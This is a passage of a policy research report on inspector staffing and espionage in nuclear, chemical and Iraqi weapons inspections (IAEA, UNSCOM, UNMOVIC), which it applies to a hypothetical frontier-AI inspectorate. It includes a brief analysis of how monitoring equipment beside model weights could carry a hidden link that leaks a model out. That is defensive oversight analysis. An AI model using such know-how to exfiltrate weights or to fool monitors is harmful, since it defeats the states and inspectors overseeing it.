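Iran has since added conditions for inspections. In August Mohammad Eslami, head of its atomic energy organisation, demanded an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) reports that in November he ruled out inspections while the sites were under threat and the agency refused to condemn the strikes. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Grossi told the board that month that Bushehr was the only place his inspectors had visited in the last quarter.

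The agency last knew Iran to have 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, and by late November inspectors had missed about 17 in a row. Grossi said in June that when inspectors return, they will first check whether the agency's seals are intact and whether anything is missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). They will also have to relearn the damaged plants, and Iran may still reject the inspectors who knew those plants best before the war.

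### Whether states should have this right

A right of rejection lets a government act on evidence of spying that it cannot show without exposing the source. If it had to wait for proof, the damage would be hard to undo. The IAEA must not pass what it learns to any state, but this rule only helps if every inspector follows it. Iran has a particular reason to worry because two states that have bombed its nuclear sites could use an inspector's knowledge to choose their next targets. It also complained in autumn 2026 about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Few inspectors would sell secrets, but the full reward is many times what one earns in a career.

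A practical argument for letting states reject inspectors is also that they might not sign an agreement that forced them to admit anyone an international body chose. The IAEA's model agreement and the Chemical Weapons Convention both include a right to refuse, which suggests that negotiators thought they needed one.

When a government rejects an inspector without giving a reason, nobody can tell whether it has removed a spy or someone who knew too much. In 2023 Iran rejected inspectors to punish other governments, without needing to suspect the inspectors of anything. Iraq went further in 1997 and tried to exclude all American inspectors, whatever their individual conduct. The threat of rejection can also affect inspections when nobody is rejected. An inspector who has spent years learning about one country may hesitate to write a report that would end that work, and a manager may send someone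 who will cause the government less trouble.

The danger from spies seems serious enough to justify some right of refusal, particularly where an inspector could copy something valuable in a few minutes. Refusals do less harm when many equally good inspectors remain. The IAEA could replace 38 inspectors in 2007 because many countries train nuclear engineers, but it had far more trouble replacing eight enrichment specialists.

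### A worked example with 200 AI inspectors

Frontier AI would be closer to the enrichment case. In an example with invented numbers, an inspectorate has 200 inspectors who have worked on frontier models, 110 of them American, 50 Chinese and 40 from elsewhere. Thirty of them can reconstruct a large training run from its records: 18 Americans, eight Chinese and four others. The United States and China each have 30 sites, and the agreement calls for four visits a year to each site, or 240 in all. A visit takes five days and needs four inspectors, including one of the 30 specialists. Each inspector spends 50 days a year in the field, close to the IAEA's average, and nobody inspects their own country.

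Each inspector can then take part in ten visits a year. Filling the 960 places on the 240 visits takes 96 inspectors, fewer than the inspectorate has. The visits require 24 of its specialists. The Chinese specialists and the four from elsewhere are just enough to cover the American sites, and 12 of the 18 American specialists cover the Chinese sites.

Now each country rejects the other's nationals.

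| | Before the rejections | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who can visit American sites | 90 | 40 |
| Inspectors who can visit Chinese sites | 150 | 40 |
| Possible visits a year, with or without a specialist (240 needed) | 240 or more | 100 |
| Possible visits a year with a specialist (240 needed) | 240 or more | 40 |

The same 40 people have to cover both countries. They could manage 100 visits if the inspectorate dropped its requirement for a specialist, but only 40 if it kept the requirement, which would leave at least 20 of the 60 sites without a proper inspection in a given year. The inspectorate would still employ 160 Americans and Chinese, who could analyse results at headquarters, but a country that would not let them into its data centres might also object to them analysing the results.

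Even this may be optimistic, because nationality is not a reliable sign of an inspector's loyalties. Many of the 40 would have worked for American developers. If 25 of them had, and China rejected those too, 15 inspectors would remain for its 30 sites, enough for little more than one visit to each a year. The test-ban treaty's rule on nationality would also reduce the pool to 40 whenever one of the two countries requested an inspection of the other, even if neither rejected anyone.

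### Rules between a free veto and none

A treaty could limit how many inspectors each country may refuse, say to ten a year. China could then refuse ten of the American specialists one year and the remaining eight the next, while still accepting 92 other Americans. A limit of ten would also have allowed everything Iran did in September 2023. The limit would therefore have to apply to all refusals in force at one time, and separately to each speciality. A country that had used up its refusals and then discovered a real spy would probably deny the spy a visa anyway, so the treaty should allow an extra refusal if the country explains its reasons to someone.

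A panel could hear a state's reasons for rejecting an inspector in private. But a state with genuine intelligence will often refuse to share it, even with three trusted judges, and a state without any can invent some. The panel also has to decide whether the inspector keeps working during the case. Allowing it gives a spy more time, while suspending the inspector lets a state use a false accusation to keep an honest one out until the case ends.

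A panel would do better to look for patterns. With a list of 130 inspectors and a core group of 24, the chance that eight names picked at random would all come from the core is about one in two million. If all eight inspectors in the 2023 withdrawals belonged to the core, Iran's choice was not random. That would not prove a bad motive, since a foreign intelligence service would also want its agents among the most experienced inspectors. The pattern could justify asking the state to accept equally experienced replacements.

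The treaty can build this in by requiring that any rejected inspector be automatically replaced by someone of equal skill. In the AI example, this would fail if China or the United States could go on rejecting the replacements, because only four specialists come from other countries. A minimum for each speciality would work better. Suppose each of the two countries must accept at least eight specialists at all times. The four from other countries count towards both totals, so China has to accept at least four Americans and the United States at least four Chinese. The inspectorate would then have 12 specialists instead of four, enough for 120 visits a year. That is half of what the agreement calls for, but three times what unlimited rejection would leave.

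China could still turn away 14 of the 18 American specialists, and the United States four of the eight Chinese, so both could exclude people they seriously suspected. But each would probably also keep the least capable specialists, so the inspectorate itself would have to set a demanding standard for who counts as one. It would also need the OPCW's ban on refusals after an inspection has been announced, and a rule that an inspector whose removal would take a state below the minimum stays designated until the state accepts a replacement. Otherwise a state could fall below the minimum, and the inspectorate would have to argue the matter before a divided board.

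## UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors and American spying in Iraq

After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq, unlike Iran, could not choose which inspectors to admit. In April 1991 the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to help the IAEA dismantle its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, and almost all of them were on loan from governments. In January 1999 American officials admitted that an eavesdropping operation set up for UNSCOM had also given the United States intelligence that it kept for itself.

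### Why governments lent the inspectors

Governments lent UNSCOM nearly all its staff, from the analysts in New York to the inspectors in the field, and paid them, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the commission that later replaced UNSCOM. UNSCOM borrowed specialists partly for speed, and was able to put its first team into Iraq within two months. Many Security Council members expected the work to take no more than a year, and UNSCOM's first head, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, thought he had taken on a short technical job. In an interview for Yale University's oral history of the UN, Ekéus (2000) recalled assuming that Iraq would cooperate because it could not export oil until it had disarmed, which cost it about $30 million a day.

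Few countries had the specialists UNSCOM needed. In an interview, Ekéus (1998) said that six or seven countries supplied almost all the experts on biological weapons. For nuclear weapons, he could turn only to the five recognised nuclear powers. Missile experts came from the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Germany. The former East German army had operated the Soviet Scud missiles on which Iraq based its own. Ekéus gave expertise far more weight than nationality when choosing inspectors.

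China declined to lend missile experts. Ekéus thought this was because specialists who work side by side can guard their countries' secrets for a few weeks, but soon start telling each other how things are done at home. A government that lends an expert can therefore learn about another country's secrets, but it also risks exposing its own.

Crossette (1999) wrote in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that UNSCOM had no way to check the people it received. Many observers assumed that some of them had a background in intelligence. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy head, saw little alternative: "The Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts."

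On paper, the borrowed inspectors had much the same duties as international civil servants. Drawing on his experience as an UNSCOM inspector, Tucker (1996) writes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that team members received the immunities of international civil servants and orders not to take instructions from any government. Ekéus also made them sign a contract to report only to him. But most returned to a government job after a mission of a few weeks, and Tucker thought national interests influenced many of them, perhaps unconsciously.

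The system also wasted experience. Governments sent some of their best people in the early years and less experienced ones later. Chief inspectors had three days of training before a mission, and the others learned on the job. UNSCOM often could not get the same inspectors back for a follow-up visit, so replacements spent much of their time learning about the site. A small core of experts in New York kept some continuity.

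### What the specialists found

These inspectors uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had not declared. Iraq said its plant at al-Hakam made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide, but inspectors noticed that the plant's spray drier could make particles too fine to settle on crops and the right size to lodge deep in the lungs. Iraq had also named only ten scientists in what it called defensive research. UNSCOM noticed that the list had no middle managers, and eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked on biological weapons. UNSCOM blew up al-Hakam in June 1996.

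That autumn, a team led by a Dutch colonel entered a collapsed bunker at Iraq's main chemical weapons site and dragged out a safe. Iraq had admitted to making 25 grams of the nerve agent VX. According to Ekéus, the papers inside showed that Iraq had made four tonnes.

UNMOVIC concluded that UNSCOM's monitoring had also deterred Iraq from resuming banned work. UNMOVIC had taken over that monitoring system and had reason to think well of it, but senior Iraqis said the same in interviews. UNSCOM probably could not have done this without specialists from the few countries that had made such weapons.

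### The interception that UNSCOM knew about

UNSCOM depended on governments for intelligence from the start. When Ekéus wrote to many of them in 1991 to ask what they knew about Iraq's weapons, only the United States answered in the first round. It also lent UNSCOM a U-2 reconnaissance plane, whose American pilots were formally under UN command, and showed senior staff satellite photographs that they could not keep. None of this was secret, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Ekéus publicly praised the help from American intelligence agencies.

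The concealment effort became clearer in August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan. UNSCOM learned that the units moving weapons and documents away from inspectors also guarded the president, and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened in to find the weapons would also learn how Iraq protected its leader. Ekéus later told Crossette that he had foreseen the friction this could cause.

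Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine intelligence officer, proposed to listen in anyway. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reconstructed the operation from interviews with American and UN officials. Ritter asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders, and Ekéus approved what he called "special collection missions" in 1996. Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The process took too long to help a team on its way to a site, but UNSCOM learned from the recordings how Iraq hid things.

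Ekéus maintained that the listening was a multinational effort that the United States did not lead, but he did not fully control what it produced. Gellman reports in *UNSCOM colluded with US* that in September 1996 Ekéus gave the CIA director a memo complaining that UNSCOM had been refused the data from three missions since January. In early 1997 he told members of the Security Council that tracking weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein.

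The Australian diplomat Richard Butler succeeded him that July. In March 1998 the United States took over the interception and replaced the portable scanners with automatic receivers. Officials told TIME that American military intelligence agents entered Iraq as members of UNSCOM to install the receivers, which they hid in ordinary-looking objects. A satellite link carried the signals to the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service.

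Washington allowed only Butler and Duelfer to see the results, and it chose what to show them. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the American agency returned only partial ones. UNSCOM staff became so suspicious that American officials arranged for them to see the raw material at the agency's headquarters. The staff could not learn from one visit what the agency would leave out afterwards.

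The reason for the takeover is still disputed. American officials said that Ekéus and Butler feared what would happen to inspectors caught with scanners in their luggage. Ritter accused Washington of pushing Britain and Israel out so that it could control the intelligence. TIME's sources said the British were tired of listening to thousands of hours of conversation, 99% of it useless. All three explanations may be true. The takeover left the operation dependent on one country, when previously three had been able to check one another.

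### The antennas in the camera equipment

UNSCOM also watched Iraqi factories through remote cameras. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment that relayed the pictures to UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters. On 2 March 1999 The Washington Post reported that the technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, published by the Arms Control Association, an American research group, pointed out that this differed from the interception already known because UNSCOM had not been told and the information had nothing to do with banned weapons.

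| | Interception UNSCOM knew about | Eavesdropping through the camera equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1996 to 1998, under American control from March 1998 | From 1996, according to the Post |
| Target | Coded radio of the units that guarded Saddam Hussein and hid weapons | Microwave links between army commanders and their units |
| Equipment | Portable scanners, then hidden automatic receivers | Antennas inside the relay equipment for UNSCOM's cameras |
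| Who knew at UNSCOM | Ekéus, Butler, Duelfer and some inspectors | Nobody in charge, according to the Post's sources |
| American government's response | Confirmed in January 1999 | Refused to comment directly |

The evidence for the hidden antennas is much weaker, because it comes mainly from unnamed American officials who spoke to one newspaper. They had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed their own government, and the story would explain some radio bursts that inspectors had noticed but could not identify. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* says the Post also reported that at least two other technicians lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA. A White House spokesman would not say whether UNSCOM had been told, but insisted that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM uncover Iraq's weapons.

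Annan, Butler and Ekéus all denied knowing of such an operation. In 2000 Ekéus said he did not know whether one had taken place, but that if it had, it was "stupid beyond belief", because it harmed UNSCOM and gave Russia and others a reason to attack it. He said the reports of undercover work mostly concerned Butler's tenure, but if the Post's date is right, the equipment was installed during his own.

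### Iraq's ban on Americans and Butler's last report

For years before the American spying became public, Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying. At the end of October 1997 it ordered the American inspectors to leave, and two weeks later it expelled those who remained. Butler withdrew most of the others rather than let Iraq choose his staff by nationality. All the inspectors, including the Americans, returned about a week later, after Russia negotiated with Baghdad.

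Butler's refusal protected a principle that the IAEA could not defend in Iran. He could refuse because the Security Council had given Iraq no right to reject anyone, and because the United States was ready to use force. Iraq's ban was a poor defence against spying, because a British or Australian inspector could have carried a scanner just as well, and the reported antennas would have kept working with no American in the country.

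On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped inspections other than routine monitoring, and on 31 October it stopped the monitoring too. In November, under threat of air strikes, it let inspectors back in. In mid-December Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully and that UNSCOM could not do its disarmament work. He then pulled his staff out. On 16 December, while the Security Council was meeting to discuss the report, the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned to Iraq.

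The White House (1999) told Congress that the decision to use force came after Butler's report. Russia's ambassador accused Butler of distorting the facts, evacuating without consulting the Council and letting the press get the report before Council members did. Iraq complained that he had picked out five incidents from 300 inspections. Butler himself had written that most monitoring inspections went smoothly. But a government hiding weapons needs to obstruct only the few visits that come close to them, so the number of smooth visits is weak evidence of whether it has any.

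Military planning had begun well before the report. The defence analyst William Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, found that senior officials in Washington had concluded by October that military action was inevitable, and that a plan was in place by November. This weakens the charge that Butler's report caused the strikes, though the report clearly provided the occasion for them. The early planning does not show that Butler wrote the report to suit Washington. But his inspectorate got its most sensitive information from one government, on that government's terms, so when he delivered a report that government found useful, he could not easily prove his independence.

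### What each side admitted

The interception became public on 6 January 1999, when The Washington Post and The Boston Globe published accounts based on sources in Kofi Annan's office. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, these sources said the United States had used UNSCOM to gather information about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this information had helped it choose targets in December. Advisers told Gellman that Annan had convincing evidence of this and was deeply alarmed.

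Annan's spokesman denied it the same day, saying in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) that Annan had only rumours, had no operational oversight of UNSCOM and was not pressing Butler to resign. One adviser had told Gellman that Annan would rather see the press report the matter than confront the UN's most important member. American officials suspected that Annan's staff had leaked the story to get rid of Butler, which is plausible but unproven.

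The Clinton administration at first described any intelligence it had gained as a by-product of inspections. It then confirmed that it had installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request, passed on the intercepted material relevant to disarmament and kept other material. Officials blamed Iraq for having the same units guard its weapons and its president. They denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein and played down the value of what they had kept.

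Butler said he had never approved help that would serve a state's own purposes. According to UN officials, he had also told Annan's aides that he knew of no eavesdropping under cover of inspections. That is hard to reconcile with the administration's statement that he received the transcripts, unless he meant only eavesdropping for American purposes. He may have believed that the intelligence he was getting was only for disarmament. But he knew that the National Security Agency sorted the material, so he could not promise that it was used only for that. In February he announced that he would not seek another term.

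When Ritter resigned in August 1998, he accused Washington of withholding intelligence from UNSCOM, but six months later his forthcoming book described much closer cooperation. Shenon (1999), in *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years*, reported Ritter's claims that the CIA had placed spies among the inspectors since 1992 and that a coup attempt in June 1996 had coincided with an inspection. Ritter said that nine CIA officers were on that inspection team and might have organised the coup attempt. He knew the operations first-hand, but he had designed one of them himself, had fallen out with Washington and did not offer proof of everything he claimed.

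Iraq's government said the reports proved its complaints were justified. It was at least partly right about American use of the inspections, but it had made the same complaint while hiding a biological weapons programme, and the inspectors it called spies had found that programme.

### Whether UN salaries would have prevented it

In March 1999 a Security Council panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, and UNMOVIC later hired its inspectors on that basis. According to RFE/RL, France had already called for inspectors who were not on loan from governments. The recommendation is based on the idea that borrowing inspectors made the spying possible, which is only partly true.

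Secondment made it easy for governments to send agents in. UNSCOM would ask a government for a technician or three linguists, and whoever arrived joined a team for a few weeks. To place an agent on a permanent UN staff, a government would have to get the agent hired over candidates from other countries or persuade an existing staff member to work for it. Both take time, and trying to recruit a staff member may fail and embarrass the government. If the UN had paid the lent technicians' salaries, it would also have removed their most obvious reason for obeying Washington, although they already had a formal duty not to take its instructions.

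But a technician on the UN payroll could have installed the camera relays without knowing what was inside them. To prevent that, UNSCOM would have needed to buy the equipment itself, or at least take it apart, and to have staff who could recognise an antenna that did not belong there. Random checks can miss tampering confined to a few units. If an inspectorate takes apart 20 of its 100 relay units at random and someone has altered ten, it has about a 90% chance of opening at least one altered unit. If someone has altered only the unit through which all the others send their pictures, the chance falls to 20%, so the inspectorate would have to open that unit every time.

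Salaries would have made even less difference to the interception that UNSCOM knew about. Ekéus approved it because he wanted to know where Iraq was hiding weapons. The head of an inspectorate staffed by UN employees might have wanted the same thing, and would still have needed a government to break the codes. UNSCOM needed either its own ability to decode and translate the recordings or several partners who could check each other's work, and it had such partners only until March 1998.

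### Three kinds of espionage risk

The Iraqi case combines dangers that need different safeguards. One is that an individual inspector leaks secrets. UNSCOM officials found that Iraq had been warned of coming inspections, apparently by Russians on the staff. In response, Ekéus told only the mission planner and the operations officer where a team would go, and the team learned its target after it had entered Iraq. This worked without anyone identifying the culprit. The approach is promising for AI inspections, where few inspectors would need to know both what a model can do and how to reach its weights.

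A state can also use the whole inspectorate as cover, as the Post's sources said the United States did with the cameras. Vetting inspectors for loyalty does little to prevent this, because every one of them may be honest. The danger would be greater in AI, where the monitoring equipment might sit beside the model's weights, the thing most worth stealing. If a device could read the weights and had a hidden link that carried one megabyte a second, it could send out an entire two-terabyte model in about 23 days. An inspected state would therefore want to examine the device before installation and control every cable that left it. The inspectorate, in turn, would have to make sure that the state had not tampered with the device.

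The hardest danger to guard against is that other states will use honest findings to choose targets. Arkin, who had seen the target list for December 1998 and spoken to almost a dozen officers and analysts, wrote that UNSCOM's folders on particular buildings became the basis for those used by pilots and missile crews. Of the 100 targets, 49 belonged to the Iraqi leadership and its security apparatus, 35 to air defence and three to the Republican Guard in the south. Only 13 were facilities linked to chemical or biological weapons or missiles. That list is difficult to reconcile with the administration's claim that no intelligence gathered for UNSCOM was used to pursue regime change.

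UNSCOM could gather some of this information without eavesdropping. Its cameras already covered the suspected missile plants, and its inspectors had catalogued machines that Iraq could not replace, as their job required. Inspectors employed by the UN would have recorded the same details, and the Security Council, whose permanent members include the United States and Britain, was entitled to their reports.

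An AI inspectorate could reduce this risk by reporting less to member states. They need to know how many chips a site has and whether its training runs stayed within the limit, but rarely which room holds the cooling pumps. Inspectors could leave floor plans and equipment lists at the site under a joint seal and open them only during visits. But if inspectors reported a violation, other governments would ask for the details before believing it, and the accused state would have good reason to fear how those governments might use them.

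## UNMOVIC and inspectors employed by the United Nations

The Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim chaired the panel that called in March 1999 for inspectors to be UN employees. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, as Springer points out, so the panel was hardly hostile to UNSCOM. But its report to the UN Security Council also proposed changing where the inspectorate got its equipment and intelligence. The Council adopted most of these ideas that December in Resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC. Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer who had run the IAEA for sixteen years, became UNMOVIC's head.

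Eleven members voted for the resolution and none against, but China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained (United Nations, 1999). France abstained even though the resolution provided the UN-employed inspectors it had asked for. Better staffing rules evidently could not settle the Council's wider disagreement over Iraq. Iraq kept the inspectors out until the autumn of 2002, so Blix led UNMOVIC for almost three years before it could begin inspections.

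### Changes to the staff and structure

Blix set out the details in April 2000 in UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. The UN would employ most of the staff as international civil servants and recruit them from as many countries as possible. Governments could still lend cost-free experts, but only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.

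He approved very few. In February 2003 the only lent staff at the Baghdad centre were New Zealand medical and communications staff and Swiss workers who refurbished the offices, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). Governments also knew less about who worked for UNMOVIC. In October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that, as far as the government was aware, seven Britons worked there full-time, and that UNMOVIC did not have to tell Britain whom it hired or what their qualifications were (Hansard, 2002).

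UNMOVIC had its own income from Iraqi oil and could buy its own equipment. Blix (2000), in *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification in Arms Control*, told trainees that UNMOVIC could accept donated equipment but did not depend on it. This independence was a sensible precaution after reports of antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays.

The plan also separated operations from analysis. At UNSCOM the same few people had planned inspections, carried them out and assessed the results, which left them little time to study information from elsewhere. UNMOVIC had one division to plan and run inspections and another to assess the findings, each with its own units for biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles.

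A College of Commissioners advised Blix. Amorim's panel had suggested a body that would include representatives of Security Council members, perhaps with one of them as chair, and would hear Iraq's complaints about inspections. The College was weaker. Its 16 members served as individuals, and Blix chaired it himself. He had to consult it on his written reports to the Council, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002), but he remained responsible for them. Some members voiced their governments' views anyway. In its compendium, a review of its own and UNSCOM's work, UNMOVIC considered this useful because the permanent members could comment informally before a report reached the Council. The same arrangement could also let governments soften a report before anyone else had read it.

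### A roster of part-time inspectors

UNMOVIC kept a small headquarters staff and trained outside experts who could come at short notice, because it did not want hundreds of inspectors waiting in New York until Iraq agreed to inspections. The experts received short-term UN contracts when UNMOVIC called them up.

All inspectors first took a basic course, usually about a month long. It covered weapons technology, related civilian industries, monitoring techniques, safety, Iraqi sensitivities and how to handle confrontations. The fifth course, held in Switzerland in early 2002, had 54 participants of about 28 nationalities (UNMOVIC, 2002). Some inspectors then took specialised training, such as a two-week chemical course in Beijing for 15 experts. The basic course was short compared with the IAEA's introductory course, but it was much more training than UNSCOM had offered.

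The table draws on UNMOVIC's quarterly reports. The last roster figure is the 380 people UNMOVIC had trained by then, minus the 49 who worked at headquarters.

| Date | Professional staff at headquarters | Experts on the roster |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | 46 | 180 |
| May 2002 | – | about 230 |
| November 2002 | 73 | 267 |
| February 2003 | 75 | about 330 |

This preparation allowed UNMOVIC to start quickly. On 8 November 2002, Resolution 1441 gave the inspectors stronger powers and 45 days to resume work. An advance team of about 30 from UNMOVIC and the IAEA reached Baghdad ten days later. The first 11 UNMOVIC inspectors, all from headquarters, arrived on 25 November, according to UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002). Inspections began on 27 November, 19 days after the resolution. UNMOVIC then called on the roster and had 43 inspectors in Iraq by 10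 December, according to the IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2002). The IAEA counted 99 by the end of the month.

Keeping the inspectors in Iraq would have been harder. UNMOVIC was already rotating them in late February, after about three months. Keeping 100 inspectors there for a year would have taken 400 three-month tours. The 330 people on the roster would have had to serve an average of 1.2 tours each, or more than three and a half months a year away from their usual jobs, and some of them were support staff. UNMOVIC left Iraq before it became clear whether employers would release their specialists that often.

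The roster also brought back some of the divided loyalty that UN contracts were supposed to remove, because its members would return to other employers after a few months. Findlay (2004), in *Preserving UNMOVIC*, sees the roster's size as a sign that states were still willing to provide inspectors, which suggests that many inspectors worked for governments. On an AI roster, many would work for the companies under inspection or their competitors.

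### Intelligence in one direction

UNMOVIC needed intelligence from governments but wanted to avoid the entanglements that had ruined UNSCOM. Blix promised that UNMOVIC would not eavesdrop, even if Security Council resolutions allowed it to. He also adopted a rule from Amorim's panel that the inspectorate could receive intelligence but not provide it.

Governments could pass intelligence only to Blix or to the head of a small office for outside information. That official judged whether it was credible and useful, and shared sensitive items only with Blix and the people he named. UNMOVIC could ask a government to clarify a report, or tell it what kind of information would help, but it did not share what its inspectors had seen in exchange for intelligence.

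Intelligence agencies usually expect something in return. UNMOVIC accepted that the rule may have discouraged some of them from sharing, since a provider wants to know whether its information was any good. By February 2003, about a dozen countries had supplied potentially relevant information, and inspectors used much of it. Nobody outside those governments knows how much more they held, or whether they kept it back because of the rule, fear of leaks or something else.

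The loss may have been smaller than it sounds, because much of the intelligence was out of date and some of it was wrong. UNMOVIC's inspections in February 2003 discredited "Curveball", an Iraqi defector who had described mobile biological weapons laboratories, according to a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq’s missing WMD, written at the time*. Inspectors generally had newer and more accurate information than governments could give them. But years of inspections had already produced detailed files on Iraqi sites. An AI inspectorate would have no such files at first, and would depend more on outside help to find an undeclared data centre.

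UNMOVIC still gave away some information. When inspectors ask an agency about a building, they reveal that they are interested in it. American crews flew a U-2 for UNMOVIC, as they had for UNSCOM, and a French Mirage also took photographs, so both governments could presumably see the pictures. UNMOVIC was also discussing Russian and German aircraft, which would have made it less dependent on any one supplier but let more governments see the pictures.

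UNSCOM had obtained its encryption with the help of a member state, and UNMOVIC continued the arrangement. Both knew that a few countries could probably break the encryption with enough effort, but they considered it more important to keep Iraq from listening. That was reasonable for inspections of Iraq, but it would be a serious mistake in an AI inspectorate, where the United States and China would be both the best eavesdroppers and the main states under inspection.

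### The experts who left

The long break in inspections probably did more damage to UNSCOM's expertise than UNMOVIC's new contracts did, although some complained that UNMOVIC had thrown that expertise away. The plan required UNSCOM's remaining specialists to compete with everyone else for the new UN posts. But about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, and UNMOVIC later estimated that it had kept about a third of the experienced staff. If both figures refer to roughly the same group, UNMOVIC kept nearly everyone who was still there. Some people may have left early, however, because they expected their government posts to end.

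Employing inspectors on UN contracts also did not solve the shortage of specialists. UNMOVIC struggled to find chemical process engineers, munitions specialists and people who understood fermenters, the vessels in which factories grow bacteria. It put more weight than UNSCOM had on recruiting from many countries, which presumably made some of these posts harder to fill. UNMOVIC argued that the wider mix of nationalities improved its judgements and made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda.

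When a finding was both technical and politically sensitive, UNMOVIC could bring in outside experts for a few days. Its own staff had assessed Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile, which had exceeded the permitted range of 150 km in tests. In February 2003 UNMOVIC asked a panel of experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States to assess it too. UNMOVIC concluded from both assessments that the missile broke the limit, and Blix ordered Iraq to start destroying the missiles by 1 March. China had declined to lend missile experts to UNSCOM but was willing to send one to this two-day meeting. An AI inspectorate could use similar panels to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability, provided its own staff controlled the evidence and drew the final conclusion.

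### Too few people for two divisions

After operations and analysis were separated, staff were supposed to rotate between the two divisions, so that analysts learned how inspectors gathered data and inspectors learned what analysts needed. UNMOVIC admits that in practice the divisions fought a "tug of war" over a small number of experienced people.

Inspections had barely begun when Iraq delivered a declaration of more than 12,000 pages, which Blix had to assess for the Security Council within two weeks. Because UNMOVIC allowed only headquarters staff to serve as chief inspectors, every team it sent out took an experienced person away from analysis. UNMOVIC thought rotating staff might have worked once people from the roster had gained experience, but the inspections ended before they could. An AI inspectorate would probably have only a few people who could reconstruct a large training run,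 so it might not have enough specialists to staff two full divisions. It could still keep the final judgement separate from the field team.

Interpreters were scarce too. UNMOVIC and UNSCOM relied heavily on documents and interviews, but many of their interpreters came from other Arab countries and did not always know Iraqi usage or the technical vocabulary. When a second translator checked a document, the meaning often changed, sometimes considerably. Checking all the thousands of pages twice would have doubled the work. Interviewers sometimes asked vague questions in the hope of a revealing answer, and afterwards disagreed about what the Iraqi had said.

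The compendium also reports that UNSCOM at first took professional photographers on inspections. Inspectors later took their own pictures, some so blurred or badly labelled that analysts could not use them. Neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC set up a reliable system for filing evidence, and some documents were lost or stolen. Technical skill was a poor guide to who should lead a team for three months in a hostile country, and UNMOVIC came to think that the ability to manage people mattered more.

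### Sixteen weeks of inspections

Between 27 November 2002 and 17 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that inspectors had never visited. At that pace, UNMOVIC would have made about 2,400 inspections a year with roughly 100 inspectors, while the IAEA now makes about 3,000 field verifications with 275 inspectors. The comparison is rough because the visits differed, and UNMOVIC thought that more time would have allowed more thorough work.

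The inspectors found some empty chemical munitions but no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned weapons programmes. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports that Blix warned this did not prove Iraq had no weapons, but also that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that missing items existed. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and found no stockpiles either. Findlay thinks UNMOVIC's reputation grew as a result.

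UNMOVIC's record is good evidence that a UN-employed inspectorate can assemble a competent staff from dozens of countries, deploy it within weeks and report findings that displease powerful governments. Blix ordered Iraq to destroy missiles it wanted to keep, and he did not endorse Washington's claims about hidden weapons. UNMOVIC also had no spying scandal comparable to UNSCOM's.

UNMOVIC's record is much weaker evidence that UN employees are better at catching a state that cheats. Iraq no longer had stockpiles, so even poor inspectors would have correctly reported finding none. UNSCOM's borrowed experts, by contrast, had exposed a large, hidden biological weapons programme. Iraq also gave UNMOVIC prompt access in almost every case, and inspectors saw no convincing sign that it knew in advance where they were going. The new staffing rules may have helped, but American troops were gathering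 in the Gulf at the time, which gave Iraq a strong reason to cooperate with any inspectors.

The war began regardless of what the inspectors found. *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) reports that UNMOVIC withdrew its international staff on 18 March and that the fighting began the next day. The inspectors' UN contracts had made it harder to dismiss them as agents of the United States, but the United States still preferred its own intelligence to their findings. In November 2003 UNMOVIC still had 350 people from 55 states on its roster, but the United States, which by then controlled Iraq, was reluctant to let them back in.

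## The OPCW's seven-year limit on service

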